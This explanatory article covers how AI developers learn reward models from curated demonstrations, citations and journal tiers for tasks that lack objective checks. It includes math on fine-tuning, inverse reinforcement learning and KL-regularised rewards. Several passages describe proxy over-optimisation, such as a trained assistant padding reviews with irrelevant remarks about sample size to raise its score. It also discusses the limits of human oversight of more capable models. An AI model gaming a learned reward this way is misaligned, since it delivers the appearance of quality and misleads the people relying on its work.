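# Learning reward signals from curated demonstrations when no objective measure exists

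## What it means to learn a reward from examples of good practice

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by using a test to give each output a numerical score, then making high-scoring outputs more likely. In chess, the score depends on who won. In competition mathematics, it depends on whether the answer matches the key. Tasks with a fixed test like these are called verifiable tasks. Much valuable work, such as writing a good short story or a kind reply to a grieving friend, has no such test. One way to get a score for this work is to collect examples of people doing it well and derive the score from those examples.

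Learning from examples of good practice is older than language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988 that learned by mimicking human drivers, because good driving is hard to write down as a formula. Sun and van der Schaar see the same difficulty in the qualities that developers want from chatbots, such as helpfulness.

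Fast progress on verifiable tasks has made the difficulty more pressing. Models now saturate hard mathematics benchmarks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely shared plot of the longest tasks that leading models can finish, measured by how long they take humans. In the original version, that length doubled every four months, or grew eightfold in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November, using longer and more open-ended tasks. Models remained weaker at judgement than at coding, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff reportedly considered none of them useful. The models were also worse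 than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, a count of zero doesn't show near misses, and yes-or-no verdicts hide partial progress, as the forum post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* observes.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. In their group's first trial of open-ended AI research, frontier agents wrote papers and expert reviewers rejected them. The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning gets little usable reward signal where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. That is plausible but may be incomplete, because open-ended tasks also tend to be long and messy, and a model could fail at them for that reason even if its developers had a perfect measure of success to train on.

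### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

Suppose a foundation wants an assistant that comments on draft research proposals. It has an archive of comments by reviewers respected throughout the field. Each draft with its comment is a demonstration, a recorded example of someone doing the task. The demonstrations are curated because the foundation picked the reviewers for their reputation.

The assistant is the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. A language model builds its output from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Sun and van der Schaar describe this process as a series of decisions in which the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next situation is that text with the token added. All of this is known exactly, but the description lacks a reward, the number that training is meant to raise, which developers have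 to get from data.

The simplest use of the archive avoids the need for a reward. Supervised fine-tuning, which the robotics literature calls behaviour cloning, adjusts the policy $\pi$ to make the reviewers' comments more probable:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the archive, $x$ is a draft and $y$ is a reviewer's comment on it. The logarithm of a comment's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so every token has equal weight. A remark that the study has no control group gets no more weight per token than a line thanking the author for an interesting read.

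Fine-tuning also teaches the policy only about situations the reviewers faced. If the assistant starts a comment in a way no reviewer would have, the archive contains no example of how to continue, and one small error leads to the next. Sun and van der Schaar add that a policy that learns only from recorded behaviour has trouble improving on what the demonstrators did.

Training against a reward $r$ changes the objective to

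$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The policy now writes the comments $y$ itself, so $r$ has to score text that no reviewer produced. A model that does this scoring during training is called a grader, also known as a reward model or judge. Developers can build one from the archive by training a critic to tell reviewers' comments from the assistant's, or by using inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward that would explain the reviewers' behavior. Either way, the score is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for the better proposals the foundation wants.

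When a task already has a reward, demonstrations only need to give the policy a starting point. Winning is well defined in Go, but random play almost never achieves it, so AlphaGo's developers first trained its policy on records of human games. Training on wins and losses then corrected mistakes it had learned from the human players. The foundation has no comparable measure to correct its reviewers, so any bad habit they share becomes part of the learned reward.

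### Why a task may lack an objective measure

Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists what makes a task easy to train on: people agree on what counts as right, and the check is fast, works on many outputs at once, has little noise and measures degrees of quality. Preparing material in advance can make some tasks easier to check. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem in seconds. For a question that asks for the name of a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous players helps, but the marker still has some checking to do.

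Tasks can be hard to verify for different reasons, though people often group them together. The forum post *Benchmarking Real Work* makes a useful first distinction between tasks whose goal is unclear and tasks whose goal is clear but where it is hard to tell whether someone reached it. A finer division matters for training, because only some hard-to-verify tasks have a right answer for the grader to identify.

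| Why the measure is missing | A question of this kind about a proposal | Is there a right answer in principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking is possible but costly | Would the planned analysis detect the effect in realistic simulated data? | Yes |
| The result comes too late | Will other laboratories build on the finding? | Yes, years from now |
| The decisive test is unsafe | Would the containment plan hold in a real leak? | Yes, but nobody should find out by trial |
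| Experts cannot state their standard | Is this a promising question? | Often, if experts' separate verdicts agree |
| People disagree | Should the author choose the safe design or the bold one? | Only if the dispute is about facts |
| There is no fact to find | Is the opening page charming? | No |

Cost is the mildest of these problems, because the foundation can pay for the expensive check on a sample of proposals and use the results to test a cheap grader. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, describes a version of this in which researchers pay a more expert person for better labels than the ones they trained on. He worries that the supply of more expert people runs out.

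Sometimes the outcomes already exist and only need to be looked up, as when a foundation has a ten-year-old archive of proposals. But *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports a common argument that research taste has extremely long feedback loops, and that even peer reviewers often cannot tell how much an idea will matter. For some conceptual work, waiting does not help, because experts still disagree years later.

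Checking an outcome can also be dangerous, and more money or time doesn't remove the danger. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, another forum post, considers AI systems that research how to keep more powerful AI systems safe. Their research might look good to human evaluators, but the direct way to verify it would be to build the more powerful system. Leike gives a more everyday example, the question of whether an AI agent harmed someone during a long task. He would not want to run the task to find out.

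Demonstrations are most useful for learning unstated standards. A reviewer who cannot say what makes a question promising still applies that standard in every comment. A rubric, which is a list of written and weighted criteria, contains only what the reviewer could put into words. The archive of the reviewer's comments may contain the rest, mixed in with everything else the reviewer does.

It is less clear what a learned reward measures when people disagree about values or when there is no fact to learn. If half the reviewers favour bold designs and half favour safe ones, a grader that averages their views could give its top score to a compromise that none of them would recommend. That score would look as precise as a score for the statistics, so the foundation has to know from another source whether its question has a factual answer.

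### From practice to a judged result

Learning from the archive starts with a practice, in this case reviewing. Someone chooses examples of it, a method turns the examples into a reward, training fits the policy to the reward, and someone judges whether the result is good. The foundation's assistant could go wrong at any of these steps, and an early failure affects the later ones.

The reviews in the foundation's archive may not be the examples of good practice it takes them for. Reviewers write in a hurry and for several readers at once, and a comment that helps a committee reject a proposal can be useless to the author. Some of the best advice in any field is also given in conversation and never recorded, so the archive could lack the best advice of even very good reviewers.

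The choice of examples also biases the learned reward. Reviewers may be respected for their own research but mediocre at commenting on other people's. If the foundation keeps only comments on proposals it later funded, the assistant sees few examples of how to tell someone that an idea will not work.

Suppose the respected reviewers ask about sample size more often than other people do. A grader can learn to reward mentions of sample size without learning when the question is apt, because reviewers in the archive tend to ask it when it is apt. The grader would still look accurate on held-out comments by the same reviewers.

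Training amplifies this sort of error. The policy generates many comments, and those that mention sample size score well, so it learns to mention sample size more often. It soon writes a paragraph on statistical power for a historian who proposes to study one medieval account book, where statistical power is irrelevant. This is over-optimisation, in which the proxy score keeps rising after the real goal has stopped improving.

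The final judgement could catch the problem if it relies on evidence that didn't go into the reward. Authors could judge the advice they receive, but at first they can report only their reaction to it, and advice that seems sensible on first reading may still make the proposal worse. Comparing revised proposals with the originals would be better, but it requires expert readers. If the foundation recruits them from the same circle of respected reviewers, the comparison won't reveal any blind spot they share.

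### Demonstrations and comparisons

Chatbot developers more often learn a reward from comparisons. An annotator sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one, and the grader learns scores that make the picks probable. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the chance that output $A$ beats output $B$ at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means that $A$ wins about 73% of the time.

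The case for comparisons is that judging work is usually easier than producing it. Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives the example of a shopper who can pick out the right smartphone without being able to build one. It also gives an exception, which is that signing your name is easier than working out whether a given scribble is your signature. When judging is easier, annotators can reward work that is better than anything they could produce themselves. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike applies this to AI safety research. Training on research done by hired people brings a model up to some starting level, and human evaluation of the model's own work should then improve it further.

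How much further a model can go depends on its judges. Leike reports an OpenAI experiment, on models of the GPT-4 generation, in which a small model stood in for the human. The researchers trained the small model on correct labels, had it label fresh data, and trained a large model on those imperfect labels. The large model did better than the small one on a range of language tasks, but hardly better on reward modelling, the task that matters here. Leike takes this as some evidence that the present kind of human feedback will stop working well once models become more capable than the people who judge them. He also warns that the argument is an analogy, because people are not small models.

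Comparisons also include examples of worse work, labeled as worse, which an archive of good work lacks. A grader that learns from demonstrations has to get its bad examples elsewhere, commonly from the policy's own output, which is assumed to be worse than the experts'. That assumption is nearly always true early in training. If the policy catches up with the experts, the grader starts giving good comments lower scores because the experts didn't write them.

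Demonstrations have the advantage of coming from outside the policy. Suppose a foundation's assistant drafts two comments on a proposal, and both miss a fatal flaw. A reviewer who chooses between them gives the foundation a valid comparison, but it contains no information about the flaw. To get the flaw into the data, the reviewer would have to write a comment.

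## How the examples are chosen and what the choice measures

Before anyone can train a model on examples of good work, someone has to decide which work counts as good. The foundation with the archive of reviews chose its examples by reputation. Other developers use votes, citations, journal acceptance or another model's score. A grader trained on the chosen examples learns to predict which work the selection rule would pick, so that rule is the first proxy objective in the process.

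A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a paper's citations depend equally on its quality $q$ and its visibility $v$, so that its selection score is $s = q + v$. If $q$ and $v$ are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, the correlation between $s$ and $q$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$. For two papers picked at random, the chance that the more cited one is also the better one is

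$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{3}{4}$$

A grader that predicted citations perfectly would still rank the worse of two papers higher a quarter of the time. Its developers would measure 100% accuracy because their test labels come from the same citation counts. Nobody knows how often the worse of two real papers has more citations, because finding out would require the measure of quality that citations stand in for.

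### What each rule favours besides quality

Votes on a question-and-answer site favour answers that many people see and can judge quickly. Early answers get more readers, and a confident wrong answer can get more votes than a correct one that takes an hour to check. A person's reputation may also come from a different kind of work, as with the foundation's reviewers.

Some kinds of paper are cited more than others. In *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?*, McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues (2026) had language models summarise computer science papers, then looked for features of the models' internal activity that separated the most cited quarter from the least cited. Simple classifiers built on these features were right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the useful features marked a paper as a survey, and others responded to the names of popular technologies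 such as big data and cloud computing. A developer who collects the most cited papers as examples of good research will therefore collect many surveys.

*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) cites an analysis of 4.3 million papers in which longer abstracts went with more citations in almost every journal. Longer abstracts may simply contain more information, but a policy can also lengthen an abstract without improving the idea. *From Newborn to Impact* (2025) describes a system that forecasts citations using the authors' reputation, the prestige of the venue and the popularity of the topic. Those inputs are sensible for a forecast, but someone trying to learn quality would want to remove them.

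Citation velocity measures how fast a paper gains citations, as the slope $b$ of a line fitted to its cumulative citations, $C(t) = a + bt$. It favours methods that other researchers can use immediately, such as a more efficient training algorithm, over work that takes years to absorb. In a small test on 38 papers about reinforcement learning for language models, leading models from late 2025 were given each paper's core idea and did poorly at predicting which papers would gain citations fastest. No human tried the task, so it is possible that the ideas contained too little information for anyone to do well.

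Benchmark results avoid some of the effects of fame. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) labels one idea better than another if it scored higher on a public leaderboard. This works only for ideas whose value shows up as a higher score on an existing test, and any errors in the leaderboard carry over to the labels. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) instead combines seven measures into an index, with the same weights for fields as different as mathematics and medicine. Combining measures can cancel out their separate errors, but if all of them favour visible papers, the index will too.

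A developer can also let a language model pick the examples, and the set then reflects that model's preferences. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had one model generate 200 research ideas from what was known in mid-2023 and another model rate them. Jiang then scored the ideas by whether they resembled papers that appeared over the next 30 months, giving more credit for matching papers that were highly cited or at top venues. Half of the ideas came from a system that searched the literature first, and these scored 2.5 times as high on average as the rest. The second model rated the two groups almost equally (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10). It also rated highly some grand, vague proposals for "unified approaches" that matched no later paper.

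### Learning research taste from citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to turn a selection rule into a reward. It defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and measures impact by citations.

The examples came from 2.1 million papers, which were paired by subfield and approximate publication date. In each pair, the paper with more citations counted as better, provided it led by at least eight citations and at least 30%. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics. A language model then read the two titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and predicted which paper had more citations. Treating citations as the correct answer made a question of taste verifiable, so reinforcement learning could reward the model with 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong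 one.

The test used 1,000 new pairs with larger citation gaps. A model got credit only if it chose the correct paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The best trained judge scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4, which had no special training, scored 81.6% and beat the trained judge in computer science by four points. Some of the gains in smaller models probably had little to do with taste. The smallest rose from 5.3% to 61.9%. Its starting score was far below chance, which suggests it had often chosen by position or failed to give a usable answer.

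Tong and colleagues also tested whether the judgement carries over to other settings:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2025, later than the training data | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| All fields, after training on computer science only | 69.7% | 76.4% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention (Altmetric scores) | 78.1% | 86.3% |
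| Biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The ICLR result is the most interesting because reviewers score a paper before it has built up many citations. However, the test kept only the top and bottom tenth of each year's papers, and the typical pair differed by about six points on a ten-point scale, which makes the choice much easier than one between two decent submissions. The Altmetric result is ambiguous, since a judge that had learned to spot attention-getting papers would also improve on it. Fame explains less than one might expect, because training still improved accuracy by roughly the same amount as elsewhere when both papers in a pair came from the same computer science professor.

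The second stage trained a model to propose ideas. It read a highly cited paper and wrote several possible follow-ups, each as a title and abstract. The judge compared every follow-up with every other, and the reward for each idea was the fraction of its comparisons that it won. In a group of $G$ ideas, an idea with $w$ wins got a reward of

$$r = \frac{w}{G-1}$$

After training, the larger generator's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time.

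Three language models decided those contests by majority vote. They were given the same prompt as the judge in training and had to pick which of the two "papers" had the higher citation count. No human expert rated the ideas, and nobody carried them out. The three models together had been right on 84.4% of real pairs, which is some reason to trust them, but the real abstracts didn't come from a system trained to win such comparisons.

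A control experiment also makes the result look less impressive. When an untrained model was the judge, the generator still beat its earlier version 73.0% of the time. Most of the improvement over 50% therefore came without citation training, perhaps because the generator learned to write the kind of abstract that language models rate highly. The citation-trained judge added 8.5 percentage points, or 12.5 when the starting papers were newer.

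Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, object that pairing papers with different goals lets a judge rely on surface cues such as a popular topic. They had a language model extract a research goal and an idea from each paper, leaving out the results, and trained a grader to sort the ideas into five levels of citations per year. The grader chose the right level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5. They also excluded about 32,000 reviews and surveys, which removes one of the biases that McCoubrey and colleagues found.

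Their experiment shows the difference between imitating examples and training on a reward derived from them. Before training, 30.66% of the generator's ideas counted as high-impact when compared with historical ideas for the same goal. Supervised fine-tuning lowered this to 26.61%. The fine-tuning set had about as many rarely cited papers as highly cited ones, so imitation taught the generator to write an average idea. Only the reward contained any information about which ideas had done well, and reinforcement learning against the grader then raised the share to 51.66%.

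### Learning it from journals

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used journal publication as the signal rather than citations. Citations come years after the decision to pursue an idea, and papers in famous journals get cited partly because of where they appear.

Researchers sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers of prestige and reduced each article to a short pitch containing its question and theoretical framing. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train models to predict the tier from the pitch. In management, they trained on 4,479 pitches and tested on 120 from articles published after June 2025. They also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members to rate the same pitches.

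| Who predicted the journal tier in management | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| Average of 11 frontier models | 31.1% |
| Average individual editor or board member | 36.2% |
| Best frontier model | 38.8% |
| Majority vote of editors and board members, ties excluded | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

The best models for the other fields ranged from 55.0% accuracy in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. The fine-tuned models also tended to be more accurate when they were more confident. On the tenth of cases where they were most confident, they averaged 94.6% across the eight fields.

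The comparison between the small model and the panel of editors was uneven, so it doesn't show that the model has better taste. Each pitch got about three expert ratings, so the "majority" was tiny. The model was given thousands of labelled examples, while the editors had to guess where the researchers had set the boundaries between tiers. The editors' agreement on the exact tier was close to chance, although they agreed moderately about which pitches were better. Most of the frontier models' errors also involved the boundaries, and six of the 11 models never put a pitch in the lowest tier.

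Asking a model which of two pitches came from the better journal removes that difficulty and narrows the gap. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 got 84.3% of such pairs right, compared with 76.0% for the same model without fine-tuning and 78.7% for GPT-5.2. Fine-tuning still helped, but much of the fine-tuned model's large lead in the four-way test seems to come from learning how the field distributes articles among tiers.

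Journal tier is also an imperfect measure of an idea's worth. The data include only published articles, so they leave out manuscripts that no journal accepted. An article in a third-tier journal may have been rejected by a better one, or its authors may never have submitted it there. The pitches also come from finished articles, and by then reviewers have often made the authors rewrite their framing. The models' predictions could therefore depend partly on the polish that a top journal demands. When the researchers cut the pitches down to brief statements of the idea, one of the smaller fine-tuned models fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, although GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%.

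The strongest reason for doubt is that the tiers change for reasons unrelated to merit. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent ones and predicted the top tier about 50% too often. Gong and colleagues attribute this to rising submissions and falling acceptance rates. An idea that a top journal would have accepted in 2017 might be rejected in 2025, though it is no worse. They call the publication record a proxy for how a field evaluates work, and warn that models trained on it may inherit a bias towards incremental research and dominant paradigms. Testing whether the models judge worth would require an outcome that journals don't control, such as whether the findings replicate.

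### Ideas that nobody pursued

A record of past choices is a poor measure of ideas that nobody chose. Jiang, for example, scores an idea zero if it matches no later paper. Among ideas from the system that searched the literature, those the rating model rated more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang takes this as a sign that language models overrate ideas that merely sound novel. That may be right, but an original idea is also less likely to resemble later papers, so the scoring would produce some of this correlation even if the novelty ratings were perfect.

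In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models write over 90,000 proposals based on literature up to 2025, then compared them with papers that researchers in four areas of computer science published in 2026. The proposals' overlap in ideas with the human papers was about 18% of the human papers' overlap with one another.

They then asked 11 reviewers, who weren't told which were which, to rate a sample of AI proposals and human papers. On expected success, proposals with no human counterpart trailed human papers by 26 points out of 100, and proposals that matched a paper trailed by 15. Both groups trailed by 11 points in overall rating. The difference in expected success suggests that most of the unpursued ideas were weak rather than overlooked by the field. This evidence is limited because reviewers identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated and may share their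 field's blind spots.

In the same data, the model whose proposals matched the most human ideas, Llama 4 Scout, got the lowest ratings from the reviewers. A policy rewarded for matching what researchers in a field will do next could therefore get better at that without producing better research.

Research papers are another possible source of examples, since they often include the authors' plans for future work. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) pairs such plans with plausible alternatives taken from similar papers. In a pilot, ten participants preferred the original authors' plan in 61% of their choices. Trehan and Chopra sensibly don't treat that plan as the correct answer. Authors also pick next steps that suit their equipment and skills, so another team could have good reason to choose differently.

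### How many examples are enough

Good examples are expensive, so developers want to know how few they can use. *LIMA* (2023) reported that fine-tuning a strong model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompt-response pairs gave competitive results on a wide range of requests. According to *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025), 750 of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and the researchers wrote the other 250. They selected for variety and a consistent assistant style. The result became associated with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model gets nearly all of its abilities from its original training and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which ones to use.

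Later work supports much of this. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task. A program of 4,358 bits was enough to bring one model to 72.2% on grade-school maths problems, when none of the unadapted models had reached 30%. In the LIMO project, described in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), researchers collected model-written solutions to 2,125 maths problems, kept the highest-scoring solution for each, and trained on the best 800. *LIMI* (2025) trained a model on only 78 examples of longer tasks. That model scored 73.5% on a benchmark for AI agents, while a related model trained on 10,000 examples from another dataset scored 47.8%.

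*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), however, argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the earlier findings suggested. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* notes that the smallest fine-tuning sets work best with larger models, which makes sense if the examples mainly draw out abilities a model already has. The LIMA researchers warned that their model was less robust than commercial ones and that such examples take a lot of mental effort to write.

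Learning a reward seems to need more data than learning a style. In Tong and colleagues' citation experiments, accuracy kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs. A thousand examples can show a model what a helpful answer looks like, but a noisy label such as a citation count only becomes informative over many cases. A small set also gives the person who chose it more influence. With 78 examples, each one makes up more than 1% of the training data, and it is hard to tell quirks in that person's taste from the standard they meant to teach.

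### What curated sets leave out

A set of good examples usually lacks failures, however large it is. Suppose 80% of the proposals a foundation funded included a pilot study. If 80% of the rejected proposals also had one, pilot studies made no difference to the decision, but if only 20% did, they may have mattered a great deal. An archive of funded proposals looks the same in both cases.

Pairs of more and less cited papers do better, because they include less successful work. But even the uncited papers were finished and posted, so the pairs leave out projects that researchers dropped after a bad first week. The judge later scores machine-written ideas, many of which a good researcher would have dropped just as quickly, and its training data contains almost no examples of such ideas.

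Discarded drafts are missing too. A published story doesn't include the clever opening that its author cut because it gave away the ending. A draft with that opening would be unusually useful for training, because it has the same author and subject as the final version and differs mainly in what the author decided to improve.

Finished work also tends to leave out the reasons behind it. A reviewer asks for a control group because the disease often clears up by itself, but the written comment may say only "please add a control group". As with the questions about sample size, a model learns the request but not when to make it. One remedy is to rewrite the examples to include the reasons, though the rewriter may guess them wrong.

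The hardest omission to notice is the case where a good practitioner did nothing. An editor leaves an odd sentence alone because it suits the narrator, or a friend listens without offering advice. Archives record actions, so they omit these decisions. Every entry in the foundation's archive is a comment that somebody chose to write, so the archive shows what reviewers say when they comment but not how often they should. An assistant trained on it will comment on every draft, including the ones that an expert would have returned unchanged. Foundations could easily fix this by also recording which drafts a reviewer read and left alone.

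### The case for imperfect signals

The main argument for using citations and journal decisions is that the alternatives also have problems and provide far fewer examples. A developer could train a model on one researcher's taste, or use a panel's verdicts as the TASTE benchmark of AI safety proposals does, but nobody could pay experts to compare 720,341 pairs of papers. Tong and colleagues also appeal to the philosopher David Hume, who thought that good critics could set a standard of taste where they agree.

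Statistics gives this argument some support. Suppose $n$ people each judge a paper, and each verdict is the sum of the paper's quality $q$, a bias $b$ that everyone shares, and an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. Their average is

$$\bar{s} = q + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i$$

and the variance of the last term is $\sigma^2/n$. With 100 judges, the typical random error falls to a tenth of its original size, and a single dishonest or eccentric judge has only a hundredth of the influence. This is how a field could have a fairly consistent ranking of journals even though individual reviewers barely agree. Gong and colleagues cite a review of 48 studies in which reviewers' agreement was only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The shared bias $b$, however, stays the same no matter how many people join in. If everyone prefers fashionable topics, a million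 citations will reflect that preference very precisely.

The delay before citations accumulate can also be an advantage. A reviewer has to judge a method from its description, but researchers who cite it five years later may have tried to use it, so their citations contain information the reviewer didn't have. Slow signals are also harder to manipulate during training, because a policy can't change past citations.

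This defence depends on the judges being at least partly independent, which is becoming less certain. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) presents evidence that different language models tend to cite the same work. In one experiment, 11 models reworded the titles and abstracts of 120 papers, and GPT-5 mini's choices of what to cite hardly changed, so its preferences evidently depend on the abstracts' content and not just their wording. If models with similar preferences write a growing share of papers, a thousand new citations could represent far fewer than a thousand independent judgements, and a judge trained on them would partly be learning the preferences of earlier models.

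## Methods that turn examples into a reward

A developer can train on the chosen examples in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the experts' outputs. Inverse reinforcement learning also uses the policy's outputs, and searches for a reward that favours the experts' outputs over the policy's. Adversarial imitation takes the reward from a critic. The more elaborate methods use more computation, and with them the training process determines more of what counts as good.

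### Supervised fine-tuning

Let $\rho(y \mid x)$ be the probability that an expert would answer prompt $x$ with output $y$. Supervised fine-tuning makes the demonstrations more probable, which is equivalent to minimising

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho}\left[\log\frac{\rho(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This is the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero only when they are identical, and it changes if you swap them. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, explain why the order matters. Here the average is over the experts' outputs, so the measure penalizes the policy heavily for giving almost no probability to something an expert wrote, and much less for sometimes writing things no expert would.

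If half of the foundation's reviewers write numbered lists and half write letters, the fine-tuned assistant has to cover both styles. If it cannot model each one well, it will also produce awkward mixtures. Minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \rho)$ instead would penalise the mixtures and let the assistant drop one style. A developer may well prefer that, but the calculation requires the probability that an expert would write each comment the assistant generates, and an archive doesn't contain those probabilities.

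Sun and van der Schaar fine-tuned models on demonstrations written by GPT-4 and scored the results with publicly available reward models. On prompts that called for a harmless reply, where good replies are much alike, GPT-2 scored as well as the demonstrations or better. On prompts that called for a helpful reply, where good replies vary more, Gemma scored lower than the demonstrations. This fits the theory, but the two tasks used different models, so variety may not fully explain the difference.

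Sun and van der Schaar's later survey gives a bound on how errors compound. If a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step when it continues expert text, the bound on its expected number of errors over $T$ steps of its own writing grows with $T^2\epsilon$. If the policy instead trains on its own text while an expert supplies the right next step, the bound grows only with $T\epsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two terms are 10 errors and 0.1. These are worst cases, but they explain why researchers want feedback on the policy's own outputs, which a learned reward can provide without an expert on hand.

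### Feature matching and maximum entropy

The oldest way to compare the policy with the experts is to describe every output by a list of numbers, its features $f(x,y)$. For a reviewer's comment, these might be its length, its number of questions and whether the reviewer asks for a control group. Suppose the unknown reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r(x,y) = w\cdot f(x,y)$. A policy's average reward is then $w\cdot\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]$. If the policy's average features equal the experts', its average reward equals theirs for any weights $w$, so the developer doesn't need to know the experts' weights. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng built a method on this observation in 2004.

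However, an assistant can match the reviewers' averages and still give bad advice. If reviewers ask about sample size on 30% of drafts, an assistant could match that average by asking about it on a random 30%, whether or not it matters to the study. The developer could add a feature for asking about sample size *when the study tests for a statistical effect*, but would then be writing down part of the standard that the demonstrations were supposed to supply.

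Many policies also share the same averages. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, picks the most spread-out of them, so that the policy commits to nothing beyond what the averages require. A language model already has sensible habits that a developer wants to keep, so the natural counterpart is to stay as close as possible to a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before training:

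$$\min_{\pi}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] = \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[f]$$

The solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,w\cdot f(x,y)}$$

To find the weights, the developer starts with a guess, samples from the resulting policy and moves $w$ in the direction $\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]$. If experts ask for a control group in 40% of comments and the policy does so in 70%, the difference is −0.3, so the weight on that feature falls. The weight stops changing when the two rates are equal.

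### How behaviour determines a reward

The exponential form doesn't depend on hand-written features. It follows from the usual way of training a language model on any reward, which is to maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For a single question, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

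$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

Substituting this for $r(y)$ in the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta\log Z$$

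The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. A reward therefore determines the best policy. The formula for $r(y)$ also lets us infer a reward from behaviour. If the experts act like the best policy for some reward, that reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of how often they give an answer to how often the reference model does, plus a constant for each question.

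Suppose a question has three possible answers and $\beta = 1$. Leaving out the constant:

| Answer | Reference model | Experts | Experts ÷ reference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Answer C has no reward because the logarithm of zero is undefined, but the underlying problem is a lack of data. If experts would choose C one time in ten, an archive of 20 answers would still have a 12% chance of not containing it. C's true ratio would be 1 and its true reward 0, which is higher than B's, so an answer missing from the archive can be better than one that appears in it.

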